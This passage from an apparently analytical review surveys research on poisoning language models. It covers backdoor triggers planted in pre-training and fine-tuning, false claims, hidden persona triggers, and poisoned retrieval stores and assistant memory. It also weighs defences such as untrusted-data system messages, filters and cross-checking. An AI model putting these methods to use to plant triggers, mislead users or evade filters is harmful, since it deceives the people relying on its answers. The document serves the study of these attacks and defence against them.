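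The controls are unusually good. Models trained without poison never issued the command, with or without the trigger, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. Success with the file path rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. This trend is worrying, but three model sizes far below the frontier are weak evidence of how larger models would behave.

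Results at lower doses were much weaker. With the rare string and 2,500 documents, the success rate was 1.4%, compared with 0.8% at a dose 20 times higher, so these figures are mostly noise from single training runs. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that were enough to make a model write gibberish contained. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as showing that poison survives post-training, but Souly and colleagues say they did not assess this.

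### False claims in continued pre-training

Developers sometimes update a finished model by continuing its pre-training on newer text, which gives false claims another way into the model. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) simulated this with 52 well-known facts and four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each fact with a plausible falsehood, such as 78 instead of 79 for the atomic number of gold. They wrote both versions in many styles, from forum posts to encyclopedia entries, and varied the share of the training text that stated the false version.

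| False share of the new training text | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, and up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives a rate of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results reach it only at 90%.

These shares are not comparable with Souly and colleagues' 0.00016%, because the new training text contained only statements about the 52 facts. The stated batch size and number of steps imply that each model was trained on roughly 900 statements about each fact. At a false share of 10%, about 90 of those statements were false, and they changed few answers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a single false sentence in the context eliminated most of the correct answers. The models and questions differ, but the gap suggests that planting a claim in the weights takes far more repetition than getting a model to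 repeat it from the context.

The abstract also says that the models' overall performance did not suffer. But their scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply. With continued training, they kept giving the false answers while their justifications broke down into repetition. A developer who ran ordinary tests would probably notice that something was wrong.

### Whether the count or the share matters

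Souly and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure poisoning by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite for a different kind of attack. They instructed one model to love a chosen target, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They filtered out answers that seemed to refer to the target, fine-tuned other models on the rest, and asked those models to name their favourite things.

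In this experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. The poisoned share was 40% in both cases.

The disagreement probably arises because clean data counteracts one attack but not the other. Ordinary text never contains Souly and colleagues' trigger, so training on it gives the model no reason to unlearn what follows the trigger. A fondness for Catholicism is meant to appear everywhere, so every neutral answer in the clean data trains the model against it.

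Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment fits this explanation. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples with little effect on the trigger that made Llama comply with harmful requests. But the added examples were harmless requests. For every poisoned example, the data always included exactly one harmful request that lacked the trigger and was refused, so the poisoned share of harmful requests stayed at one half.

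Share also matters for damage to a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) compares the perplexity of ordinary text under a poisoned and a clean model. If ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, the relative increase is approximately

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. This law describes how much worse the model gets at predicting text in general. It doesn't predict whether a trigger will work.

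*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where clean data makes a poison stronger, whereas both sides of the dispute assume that it weakens the poison or has no effect. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. After fine-tuning on 5,000 of these lists, a fresh copy of the model never answered Michael in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists for other users, written without the German instruction, which reduced the poisoned share of the training data from 100% to about 5%. With this mixture, the model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English.

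Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so extra training time does not explain the effect. Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists resolve an ambiguity in the poisoned data, where the number task and the name Michael always occur together. The model can link the German influence to either, and it mostly links it to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without that influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Removing the names from the data eliminated the effect in all nine settings the researchers tried.

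They express this in a simple regression model. The share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists blaming the task and the trigger, respectively. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after the addition of 100,000 clean ones. They chose the constants by hand, so the closeness to 72% is not evidence for the model. The formula also implies that clean data can't help without enough poison, and in the experiments about 500 poisoned lists were the minimum.

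Similar clean data had the same effect on other tasks, but unrelated data usually did not. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate of German answers back to 0%. All the language-model experiments involved fine-tuning two small models, so it is unclear whether anything similar happens in pre-training.

Including examples without the trigger may help an attacker who poisons the context, too. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 followed a rare-word trigger more often when eight of 16 examples contained it than when all 16 did, although each prompt had about eight wrong labels. The contrast with the eight examples that lacked the trigger may have made its role clearer.

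### Triggers that have to survive other people's prompts

Many in-context attacks assume that the attacker controls the whole prompt. Someone who trains a trigger into a model and releases it has to leave the prompts to the users. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, built this into their definition of a successful attack. The attacker picks a task, such as sentiment classification, and a target label y*. The attack succeeds if

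P[F(t(x); p, l, S) = y*] ≈ 1

for every reasonable choice of p, l and S. Here t(x) is an input with the trigger added, F is the model's answer, p is the layout of the prompt, l is the choice of words for the labels, and S is the set of few-shot examples. The user chooses all three, and the attacker never sees them. The model must also stay accurate on inputs without the trigger and keep its ability to do other tasks.

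Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters on ordinary and triggered examples. Training used a single layout for each task and minimised

L(θ̂) = −E[log f(y | x)] + λ‖θ̂ − θ‖

The first term of the objective is small when the model with new weights θ̂ outputs the labels in the poisoned dataset. The second term penalises moving far from the original weights θ, to preserve the model's other abilities. This penalty also made the trigger work better with unfamiliar prompts.

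They then tested the sentiment trigger on 12 new prompt layouts. One ended with "My friend asked me if I would recommend the movie, I said", which the model should complete with yes or no. GPT-J, the largest model, gave the target label more than 90% of the time on all 12, while smaller models were less consistent. Layouts that produced higher accuracy also made the trigger more effective, so a user who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate one tends to choose one on which the attack works well.

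The attack did less well at preserving the model's other abilities. After GPT-J learned the sentiment trigger, its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from about 28.5 to 11.8 for German to English, and its accuracy on news topics fell by 22 points. Anyone who compared the poisoned model with the original on those tasks would have seen the damage.

Someone with access to the weights could also remove the trigger fairly easily. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned 2.7-billion-parameter model on ordinary text for 500 steps, compared with about 400,000 for the original pre-training. Fine-tuning on books cut the attack success rate from 97% to 6%, the same as in the unpoisoned model. Web text cut it to 13%, but Wikipedia articles cut it only to 37%.

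Other poisons have been much harder to remove. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on reasoning models still succeeded 80.0% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data, down from 81.0%. In a smaller model, two passes of preference training lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened their German-language trigger, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. Training has no equivalent to deleting a bad document from a prompt and being sure that its effect is gone.

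A user without access to the weights can only change the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues added the trigger to the few-shot examples while keeping the labels correct, which showed the model that the trigger made no difference to the label. This weakened the attack, especially in the smaller models, but a user has to know the trigger to use this defense.

### Contrary examples against a trained persona

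Berczi and colleagues compared fine-tuning and context more directly, using the same biographical facts in both. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts about Hitler, saved a copy after each of five epochs (passes through the data), and then gave the copies contrary examples in the context. In one example, the question is whether the speaker wears glasses, and the answer is that an AI has no physical form.

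Fine-tuning had lowered the model's alignment score, and they measured how much of this alignment gap the contrary examples closed. If fine-tuning lowered the score from 90 to 50, for instance, recovering 68% of the gap would raise it to about 77, and recovering 14% would raise it to about 56.

| | After two epochs | After five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity answers matching Hitler, before contrary examples | 71% | 99% |
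| Alignment gap recovered | 68% | 14% |

Berczi and colleagues describe the later persona as having "crystallised", but their own formula allows a less dramatic explanation. It treats fine-tuning and context as additions to the same log odds:

log odds of the persona = prior + Δ(fine-tuning) + Δ(context)

Suppose the contrary examples lower the persona's probability from 71% to 20%, dividing its odds by about 10. Dividing odds of 99 to 1 by the same factor leaves about 10 to 1, or 91%. The same evidence therefore lowers the probability a lot after two epochs and only a little after five, even if the persona has not become more resistant. Many more contrary examples should eventually overcome the persona if the effects simply add up, but not if it has become more resistant.

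After one or two epochs of fine-tuning, the model was more likely to identify as Hitler with four or eight contrary examples than with none. Berczi and colleagues think the examples' question-and-answer format, which matched the fine-tuning data, influenced the model before the content of the answers did.

The researchers also fine-tuned a model to take on the Hitler persona only when the question had special markers around it, as they had previously done through the context. With the markers, the model identified as Hitler in 60% of answers. Contrary examples reduced this rate to 0% when they had the same markers, but raised it to 72% when they didn't.

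They interpret the rise as evidence that the model keeps separate beliefs about its identity for prompts with and without the markers. The drop to zero supports that interpretation well, but the rise hardly does, because if each rate comes from 100 answers, as in the post's other experiments, a 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. The unmarked examples clearly failed to weaken the trigger. This is discouraging for defenders, who can only write unmarked examples if they don't know about the markers.

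### What a result in one setting says about the other

The Hitler facts changed GPT-4.1 in both settings, and Berczi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and in-context learning seem to act on the same underlying beliefs. They suggest a pre-release test that counts how many harmless examples it takes to induce a harmful persona. Such a test would be an easy way to predict what a dataset would do in training if the two settings were interchangeable, but there is good evidence against relying on it to show either that a dataset is harmful or that it is safe.

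An attack that works in the context may fail in training, where the poison has to compete with everything else the model learns, survive post-training, and work in prompts that the attacker didn't write. ICLAttack mostly failed once its trigger sentence moved to the beginning of the review, so its results are weak evidence about a trigger that has to work anywhere. The poison also has to teach a behaviour that the model is capable of at that stage, and Zhang and colleagues' jailbreaking attack failed because it didn't meet this condition.

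The most effective form of poison can also differ between prompts and training data. Liu and colleagues' harmful answers affected Gemini far more as demonstrations than as documents, but Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse in pre-training. Documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, led to the 92.7% success rate, while sample conversations in which an assistant followed the rule led to 3.2%. The two studies planted quite different behaviours, and Vetter and colleagues found that responses to instructions did more harm than documents in fine-tuning, so these results don't establish a general ranking. But an attacker who had perfected demonstrations in a prompt could easily choose the weaker form for pre-training.

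A dataset's failure in the context is even less informative about its effect in training. Datasets of archaic bird names, dishes and cities did essentially nothing in Berczi and colleagues' prompts, although they had shifted models' behaviour broadly in fine-tuning. The comparison isn't exact, because the post doesn't name the model used for the failed prompts, and fine-tuning repeats its examples over many steps. A trial fine-tuning run can also mislead. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the archaic bird names alone, it adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of answers to the trigger name. Adding modern bird names under other users' names raised this to 71.9%, so a trial run without this clean data would have made the dataset look nearly harmless, as would testing it in a prompt.

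The difference is similar for bad medical advice. Fine-tuning on it is a standard way to misalign a model, but putting demonstrations of it in Gemini's context had only a weak effect.

One likely reason is that a model can decline to follow what it reads. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misaligned answers after reckless examples in Liu and colleagues' small test, but this shows only how their current weights respond to a prompt. Training on the same examples would change those weights, and a model can't refuse an update. To find out whether a dataset is safe to train on, a developer therefore has to train a model on it, along with the other data that will be used, and then test that model on subjects the dataset never mentions. These tests can still miss a trigger that the tester doesn't know about.

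## What happens in deployed systems that search, retrieve and remember

A developer can measure precisely how a model responds to a poisoned document and still not know how often that document would mislead users. In a working application, other software decides what the model reads, and someone or something may check the answer before it does any harm. Poisoned text therefore has to get through four steps:

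1. The application fetches the text, for example as a search result.
2. The text survives whatever the software does next, such as splitting, ranking, cutting or summarising.
3. The model follows the text in its answer.
4. Nothing afterwards catches the error, whether a filter, a second source or a sceptical user.

The probability of harm is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

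P(harm) = P(fetched) × P(survives) × P(followed) × P(missed)

With invented values of 30%, 80%, 90% and 60%, this gives

0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 0.13

An experimenter who pasted the same text into the prompt would report a success rate of 90%, about seven times the true risk. Most laboratory experiments on in-context poisoning insert the text this way, so they measure only the third step.

Because the risk is the product of the four values, a defender can halve it by halving any one of them. The third may be the hardest to reduce, since the model still has to use what the application retrieves.

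But an attacker can beat these averages by choosing a question that no other page answers. The application will then almost certainly fetch the attacker's page, and the user will have nothing to compare the answer with. Invented values of 98%, 95%, 90% and 95% for this case give a product of 80%, close to the laboratory figure.

### Text that gets lost on the way

Context windows are limited in size, so software has to shorten long conversations. Suppose an application has room for 8,000 tokens and a conversation has reached 20,000. Keeping the latest 8,000 removes a trigger in the user's opening message, while keeping the first 8,000 preserves that trigger but may remove a document the application just fetched. The same trigger can therefore work in one application and fail in another that runs the same model.

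Some software summarises older turns instead of cutting them. A trigger made of random symbols probably won't survive this, because it has no meaning to summarise. A false fact in plain language is more likely to survive, because summaries are meant to keep facts. Triggers that depend on exact wording should therefore be less likely than false claims to last through a long conversation.

Lost triggers can also make safety tests hard to interpret. If a tester adds a trigger and the model behaves normally, the model may be robust, or the trigger may never have reached it. The tester can tell which only by checking the exact tokens the model received.

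### A hot-dog championship that never took place

Early in 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking, though Claude did not repeat it as fact. This is Germain's own account, from the article that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Poisoning AI Training Data*.

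Despite that title, the case looks like poisoning of the context. For the page to have reached the weights, two companies would have had to collect it, train on it and release the retrained models within a day. Germain also noticed some answers mentioning that the page might be a joke. When he added the line "this is not satire", the chatbots seemed to take the page more seriously for a while, which suggests that they were reading its current version. According to the technology site Futurism, the trick targets questions that AI tools answer by searching the web because their training data doesn't contain the answer.

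Less than four hours after Schneier's post appeared, an anonymous reader pasted into the comments an answer from Grok that mentioned Schneier's blog. If the answer is genuine, Grok must have found the post through a search. A crawler may also collect Germain's page for a future training set, but that would be a separate effect.

The first step of the chain was unusually easy here. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search-trend data for the topic is a flat line, so there was hardly any competition for the top result. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a similar page that ranked herself first, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. Germain told Pierre-Louis, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that this was probably because other pages now supported his claim, including several blog posts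 and his own BBC article, even though that article called the story false.

Claude may have given a different answer because it didn't search the web, because it searched but didn't find the page, or because it read the page and doubted it. Only the last would show that the model itself was more resistant, and a single demonstration isn't enough to tell which happened.

Germain repeated his result with a second page, which named invented traffic officers who were supposedly good at hula-hooping. When Pierre-Louis searched for the topic during their interview, Google's AI Overview gave her the invented names.

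Much less is known about how often commercial pages have the same effect. Germain says he found AI answers about health products and personal finance that drew on fake studies and promotional material. He also mentions an unnamed study of requests for the best product of some kind. He says that in about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. This figure is second-hand, and a chatbot can cite a biased page without repeating a false claim. A proper audit would identify specific planted claims, ask several chatbots the same questions many times, and compare the answers with those from before the pages went up.

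### Planted documents in a large store

The best-known experiment on poisoned retrieval is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). It assumes an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, such as Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, and adds a few texts to the store that the application searches. Part of each text resembles the question, so that the retriever (the component that searches the store) selects it, and the rest supports the false answer. With five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 clean ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions from one standard dataset. The attacker could not read the store, query the model or use the retriever.

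Five texts are about 0.0002% of that store, but this share matters little because the model reads only the few texts the retriever selects. If an application gives the model five texts and the attacker wrote all of them, everything the model reads about the question is false. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved texts.

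The 97% figure covers the first and third steps together, which is more than most experiments cover. But it is for an attacker who knows what users will ask and an application that passes retrieved texts straight to the model. Many applications now split documents into chunks before searching them, then use a second model, called a reranker, to put the best chunks first.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested what splitting does to planted documents. They compared the best chunk's similarity to the question with that of the whole document:

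retention = (highest similarity of any chunk) / (similarity of the whole document)

In one set of tests, rerankers reliably kept a chunk only if its retention was at least 0.70. When 100 PoisonedRAG documents were split into chunks of size 128, median retention was 0.319, and every document fell below 0.70. With chunks of size 512, the median was about 0.71, so the outcome depends heavily on chunk size, which the attacker usually can't see.

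Retention measures similarity, not how often the model gives the false answer. It is also hard to see why splitting the texts would do so much damage, because they are short. Zou and colleagues describe a few of their texts as totaling hundreds of tokens, so a single text should nearly fit in one 128-token chunk, if chunk size is measured in tokens.

Nie and colleagues' account of what rerankers prefer is more convincing. They report that rerankers favour coherent passages that answer the question directly over text that merely resembles the question. This preference should remove clumsy poison, but it would do little against a plainly written false article like Germain's. Coherent passages are also the most likely to influence models' answers.

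Newer models may resist some planted texts even after retrieving them. *DisarmRAG* (2025) found that standard poisoning succeeded less than 31% of the time against two reasoning models that could correct themselves. But an attack that also tampered with the retriever succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Following an attack from search to recommendation

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the first three steps separately in a product-search system. The attacker edits one product's description so that the system will recommend it. A retriever finds ten products, a reranker passes the best five to a language model, and the model recommends three. Before the attack, each target product ranked tenth, so it would not have reached the model.

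The study tested seven attacks on 200 searches with each of two retrievers. All seven are prompt injections, but a false claim about a product would have to get through the same steps. The table shows results averaged over the two retrievers. The last column is the share of targets that the model recommended divided by the share that reached the model.

| Attack | Retrieved | Reached the model | Recommended | Recommended, if it reached the model |
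|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 72% |
| CORE-review | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 76% |
| CORE-reason | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 79% |
| TAP | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 94% |
| Three gradient-based attacks | 71–77% | 2–5% | 1–2% | too few cases |

CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP use another language model to write and revise persuasive text. The gradient-based attacks use the model's weights to calculate which tokens to choose.

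Most of the difference between these attacks arises before the model reads anything. The last column shows the third step of the chain, which varies much less among the first four attacks than the final result does. On that step alone, TAP would rank first by a wide margin, but it ranks third over the whole chain. The fixed command would look about as good as CORE-review on that step, but over the whole chain it succeeds less than a third as often.

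The fixed command fails early because it dilutes the product description, which then matches the search less well. CORE-reason's text, however, tends to repeat the user's search terms, and the attack succeeded slightly more often in the full system (53.5%) than when the researchers placed the edited product in the list themselves (49.5%). Retrieval therefore doesn't always filter out attacks, and it can help an attacker who writes for both the search engine and the model.

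Yin and colleagues correctly say that the gradient-based attacks largely fail before they reach the model. Retrieval isn't the main reason, though, because these attacks scored only about 1% to 2% even when the researchers skipped retrieval.

The experiment used one small model, Qwen3-8B, as both reranker and recommender, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to attack. They also left out ratings and sales figures, which a real shop would use and a seller can't easily forge. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how any particular commercial assistant would behave. The finding that success at one step doesn't predict success over the whole chain is more likely to hold elsewhere.

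### How memory carries the effect into later sessions

An assistant with memory saves notes during or after a session and adds the relevant ones to the context of later sessions, so an in-context effect can outlast the conversation that caused it.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express this in two lines. Let M be the stored notes, U the user's input in the first session (a question and perhaps a document), and U′ the input in a later one. W is the process that writes notes, R the process that retrieves them, and G the model. Then

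M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The poisoned document is in U but not in U′, yet the later answer y still depends on it through M′. For example, a marketing page might lead an assistant to store a note that the user prefers a certain drink brand, and that note could bias a shopping conversation weeks later.

For this to work, the assistant has to write the note, retrieve it in the right conversation and act on it, so the overall chance of success is again the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the writing step with 700 pairs of documents and planted notes. GPT-5.5 stored the planted note in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 notes designed to influence an agent's actions.

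Across all steps, with a separate program managing the memory, the attack produced the intended behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of the conversational tests. In agent tasks related to the planted note, the rate reached 66%. It is unclear which step the paper's 60–89% range describes. The abstract gives it as the share of retrieved notes that led to the attacker's intended action, but the introduction gives it as the share of notes that the assistants retrieved.

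The first session involves prompt injection, because the document contains an instruction designed to make the assistant store the note. By the second session the instruction is gone, and the model reads what looks like an ordinary fact about the user. A filter that searched the later context for commands would find nothing, so the best time to catch the attack is when the assistant writes the note. But some memory managers run after the conversation, when checks on the conversation itself come too late. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences led assistants to write fewer false notes, but worked unevenly across models and against attackers who adapted.

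*MemPoison* (2026) tested whether a false note matters less as true ones accumulate, using two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, with GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B. Increasing the stored history from 50 records to 500 lowered the rate of corrupted behaviour by 11 to 25 percentage points, or between a fifth and two-fifths, leaving it at 39% to 44%. Accuracy without poisoning also fell, by 1.4 to 7.6 points. The limited reduction in corrupted behaviour is roughly what one would expect if the retriever picks notes by relevance, since unrelated notes don't compete with the planted one. An alternative retrieval method left a rate of about 21%.

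Deleting the planted note may not end the attack. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted text in the result of a single tool call and tracked its effects through sequences of later tasks with five open-source memory systems. All five were susceptible, though to very different degrees. The paper distinguishes persistence, where the assistant keeps retrieving the original note, from propagation, where the poison spreads to new notes. Suppose a planted note says that the user wants every invoice copied to a certain address. The assistant sends an invoice there and stores a record of doing so. If someone later deletes the original note, the record remains and may be enough to make the assistant do the same again.

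MemoryDojo keeps retrieved notes out of new records so that the software doesn't copy old poison into each new note. A product without this precaution could spread the poison faster.

Yang and colleagues also measure success in two ways, and the results can differ widely. The first measure is the share of task sequences in which the attacker's goal occurs at least once after the planting, and the second is the share of all later tasks in which it occurs. If each of ten sequences has 20 later tasks and the attack works once in each sequence, the first measure is 100% and the second is 5%. The first is the relevant measure when the attacker wants a single password leaked, while the second is more informative when the attacker wants to bias shopping advice.

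### Marking retrieved text as evidence

Developers can choose how their application presents published text to the model, even though they can't control what strangers publish. Liu and colleagues had already shown the effect of continuation framing on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they repeated the comparison with a working retrieval system. They built a store with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents, asked 24 questions about finance and 24 about extreme sports, and retrieved eight documents for each question. Gemini received the same eight documents either as evidence to consult or as behaviour to continue. A judge model counted how many of its answers were unsafe.

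| Subject | Share of retrieved documents that were harmful | Unsafe answers, documents as evidence | Unsafe answers, documents as behaviour to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 26% | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Sports | 46% | 2.6% | 54.5% |

The prompts contained no instruction to answer safely, so the low rates in the evidence condition are encouraging. However, at least half of the retrieved documents were safe, so Gemini could compare the harmful ones with them. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker had written all eight documents. Also, these rates measure reckless advice, which a model can recognise, whereas a false price or date gives no sign that it is false.

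These questions covered the same subjects as the documents. When Liu and colleagues asked the unrelated questions from their main tests, the financial documents produced coherent misaligned answers in 4.5% of cases with the instruction to continue and in none without it. The difference was not statistically significant after correction.

They then tested a defence against prompts that told Gemini to continue the harmful pattern. Some of these prompts gave the instruction directly, and others presented it as coming from an authority. The defence was a system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence. Models generally give system messages priority over the user's text. The user's message was the same with and without this system message. In a variant, tags around the harmful text labelled it as untrusted data, and the system message explained how to treat text with that label.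 The table gives the broad misalignment rates.

| Attack | Finance, no system message | Sports, no system message | Either subject, with system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 53.3% | 49.5% | 0% |
| False authority | 40.0% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Direct instruction, tagged text | 47.6% | 49.5% | 0% |
| False authority, tagged text | 16.2% | 13.3% | 0% |

Each zero means that none of the 105 responses per subject was positive, so the true rate could be as high as 3.5%. Tags without a system message appear to have weakened the false-authority attack considerably but had almost no effect on the direct instruction.

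A defence like this could easily make the model ignore the documents altogether. To test for this, the researchers hid a verification code in the untrusted block and asked Gemini to find it, while an attacker tried to make Gemini report that the code was invalid. Gemini gave the right code in all 64 cases in every condition with a system message. Without a system message, an attack reduced this to 15 of 64.

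That result is good for usefulness, but it also shows the limit of the defence. A model that still takes a true code from an untrusted document will presumably also take a false refund limit from one, because the system message stops the model from copying behaviour in the text but doesn't establish whether the text is true.

Liu and colleagues warn that the message isn't a general defence against injection. They tested fixed attacks on one model, not attacks optimised against the message or spread over several turns. The message also both identifies where the text came from and has a higher-priority position, and they can't tell from the experiment which of these matters. They recommend using it in addition to screening content and limiting what an agent's tools can do.

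### Filters and false alarms

A filter can remove suspicious documents before the model reads them. Zou and colleagues tried to detect their planted texts by looking for improbable wording, and to disrupt them by paraphrasing. They found both defences insufficient. This isn't surprising, since the part of each text that supports the false answer is ordinary prose.

Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made filters on their product descriptions. The best, Meta's Prompt Guard, raised no false alarms and caught most of the fixed commands, but missed almost every description written by CORE-review or CORE-reason. These were the two most successful attacks over the whole chain, and none of the three filters was effective against them. A developer who tested a filter only on obvious commands would therefore greatly overestimate how much protection it gave.

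The researchers then fine-tuned Prompt Guard on examples from 104 product searches. On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and clean descriptions, it reached an average F1 score of 96.9%. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They conclude that the attacks are easy to detect. But they split the training and test data by search, and apparently not by type of attack, so the result doesn't show how the filter would handle a new type of attack.

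The filter's main drawback is false alarms, which make up a larger share of its alarms when attacks are rarer. When about one description in ten was an attack, 29% of the alarms were false. The published averages imply that, in 1,000 descriptions with 100 attacks, the filter would catch about 95 attacks and wrongly flag about 39 of the 900 clean descriptions. If only one description in 1,000 were an attack, it would wrongly flag about 44, so roughly 98% of its alarms would be false. Yin and colleagues are right that this is mostly due to the proportions rather than a flaw in the filter, but honest sellers' products would still disappear from the results.

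### Cross-checking against other sources

Comparing several sources makes the attack harder because the planted texts then have to outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. This defence doesn't depend on anyone recognising planted texts by their appearance. Xie and colleagues' results for GPT-4 suggest that even a single correct passage can help a good deal.

A strict rule, such as accepting a claim only if two sources support it, can also block true claims. Much of what people use retrieval for appears in only one place, such as a shop's opening hours or a company's new returns policy. If 1,000 claims each appear on a single page and ten of them are planted, the rule blocks those ten along with 990 true ones. An application could limit the rule to subjects where an error could do serious harm, such as medicine or investments, or it could give the answer and tell the user that it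 comes from only one page.

The sources also have to be independent, which counting pages doesn't establish. An attacker can publish the same claim on several sites, and honest writers may copy it without checking. If Germain is right about why Notopoulos's page failed, even an article that exposes a false claim can count as support for it.
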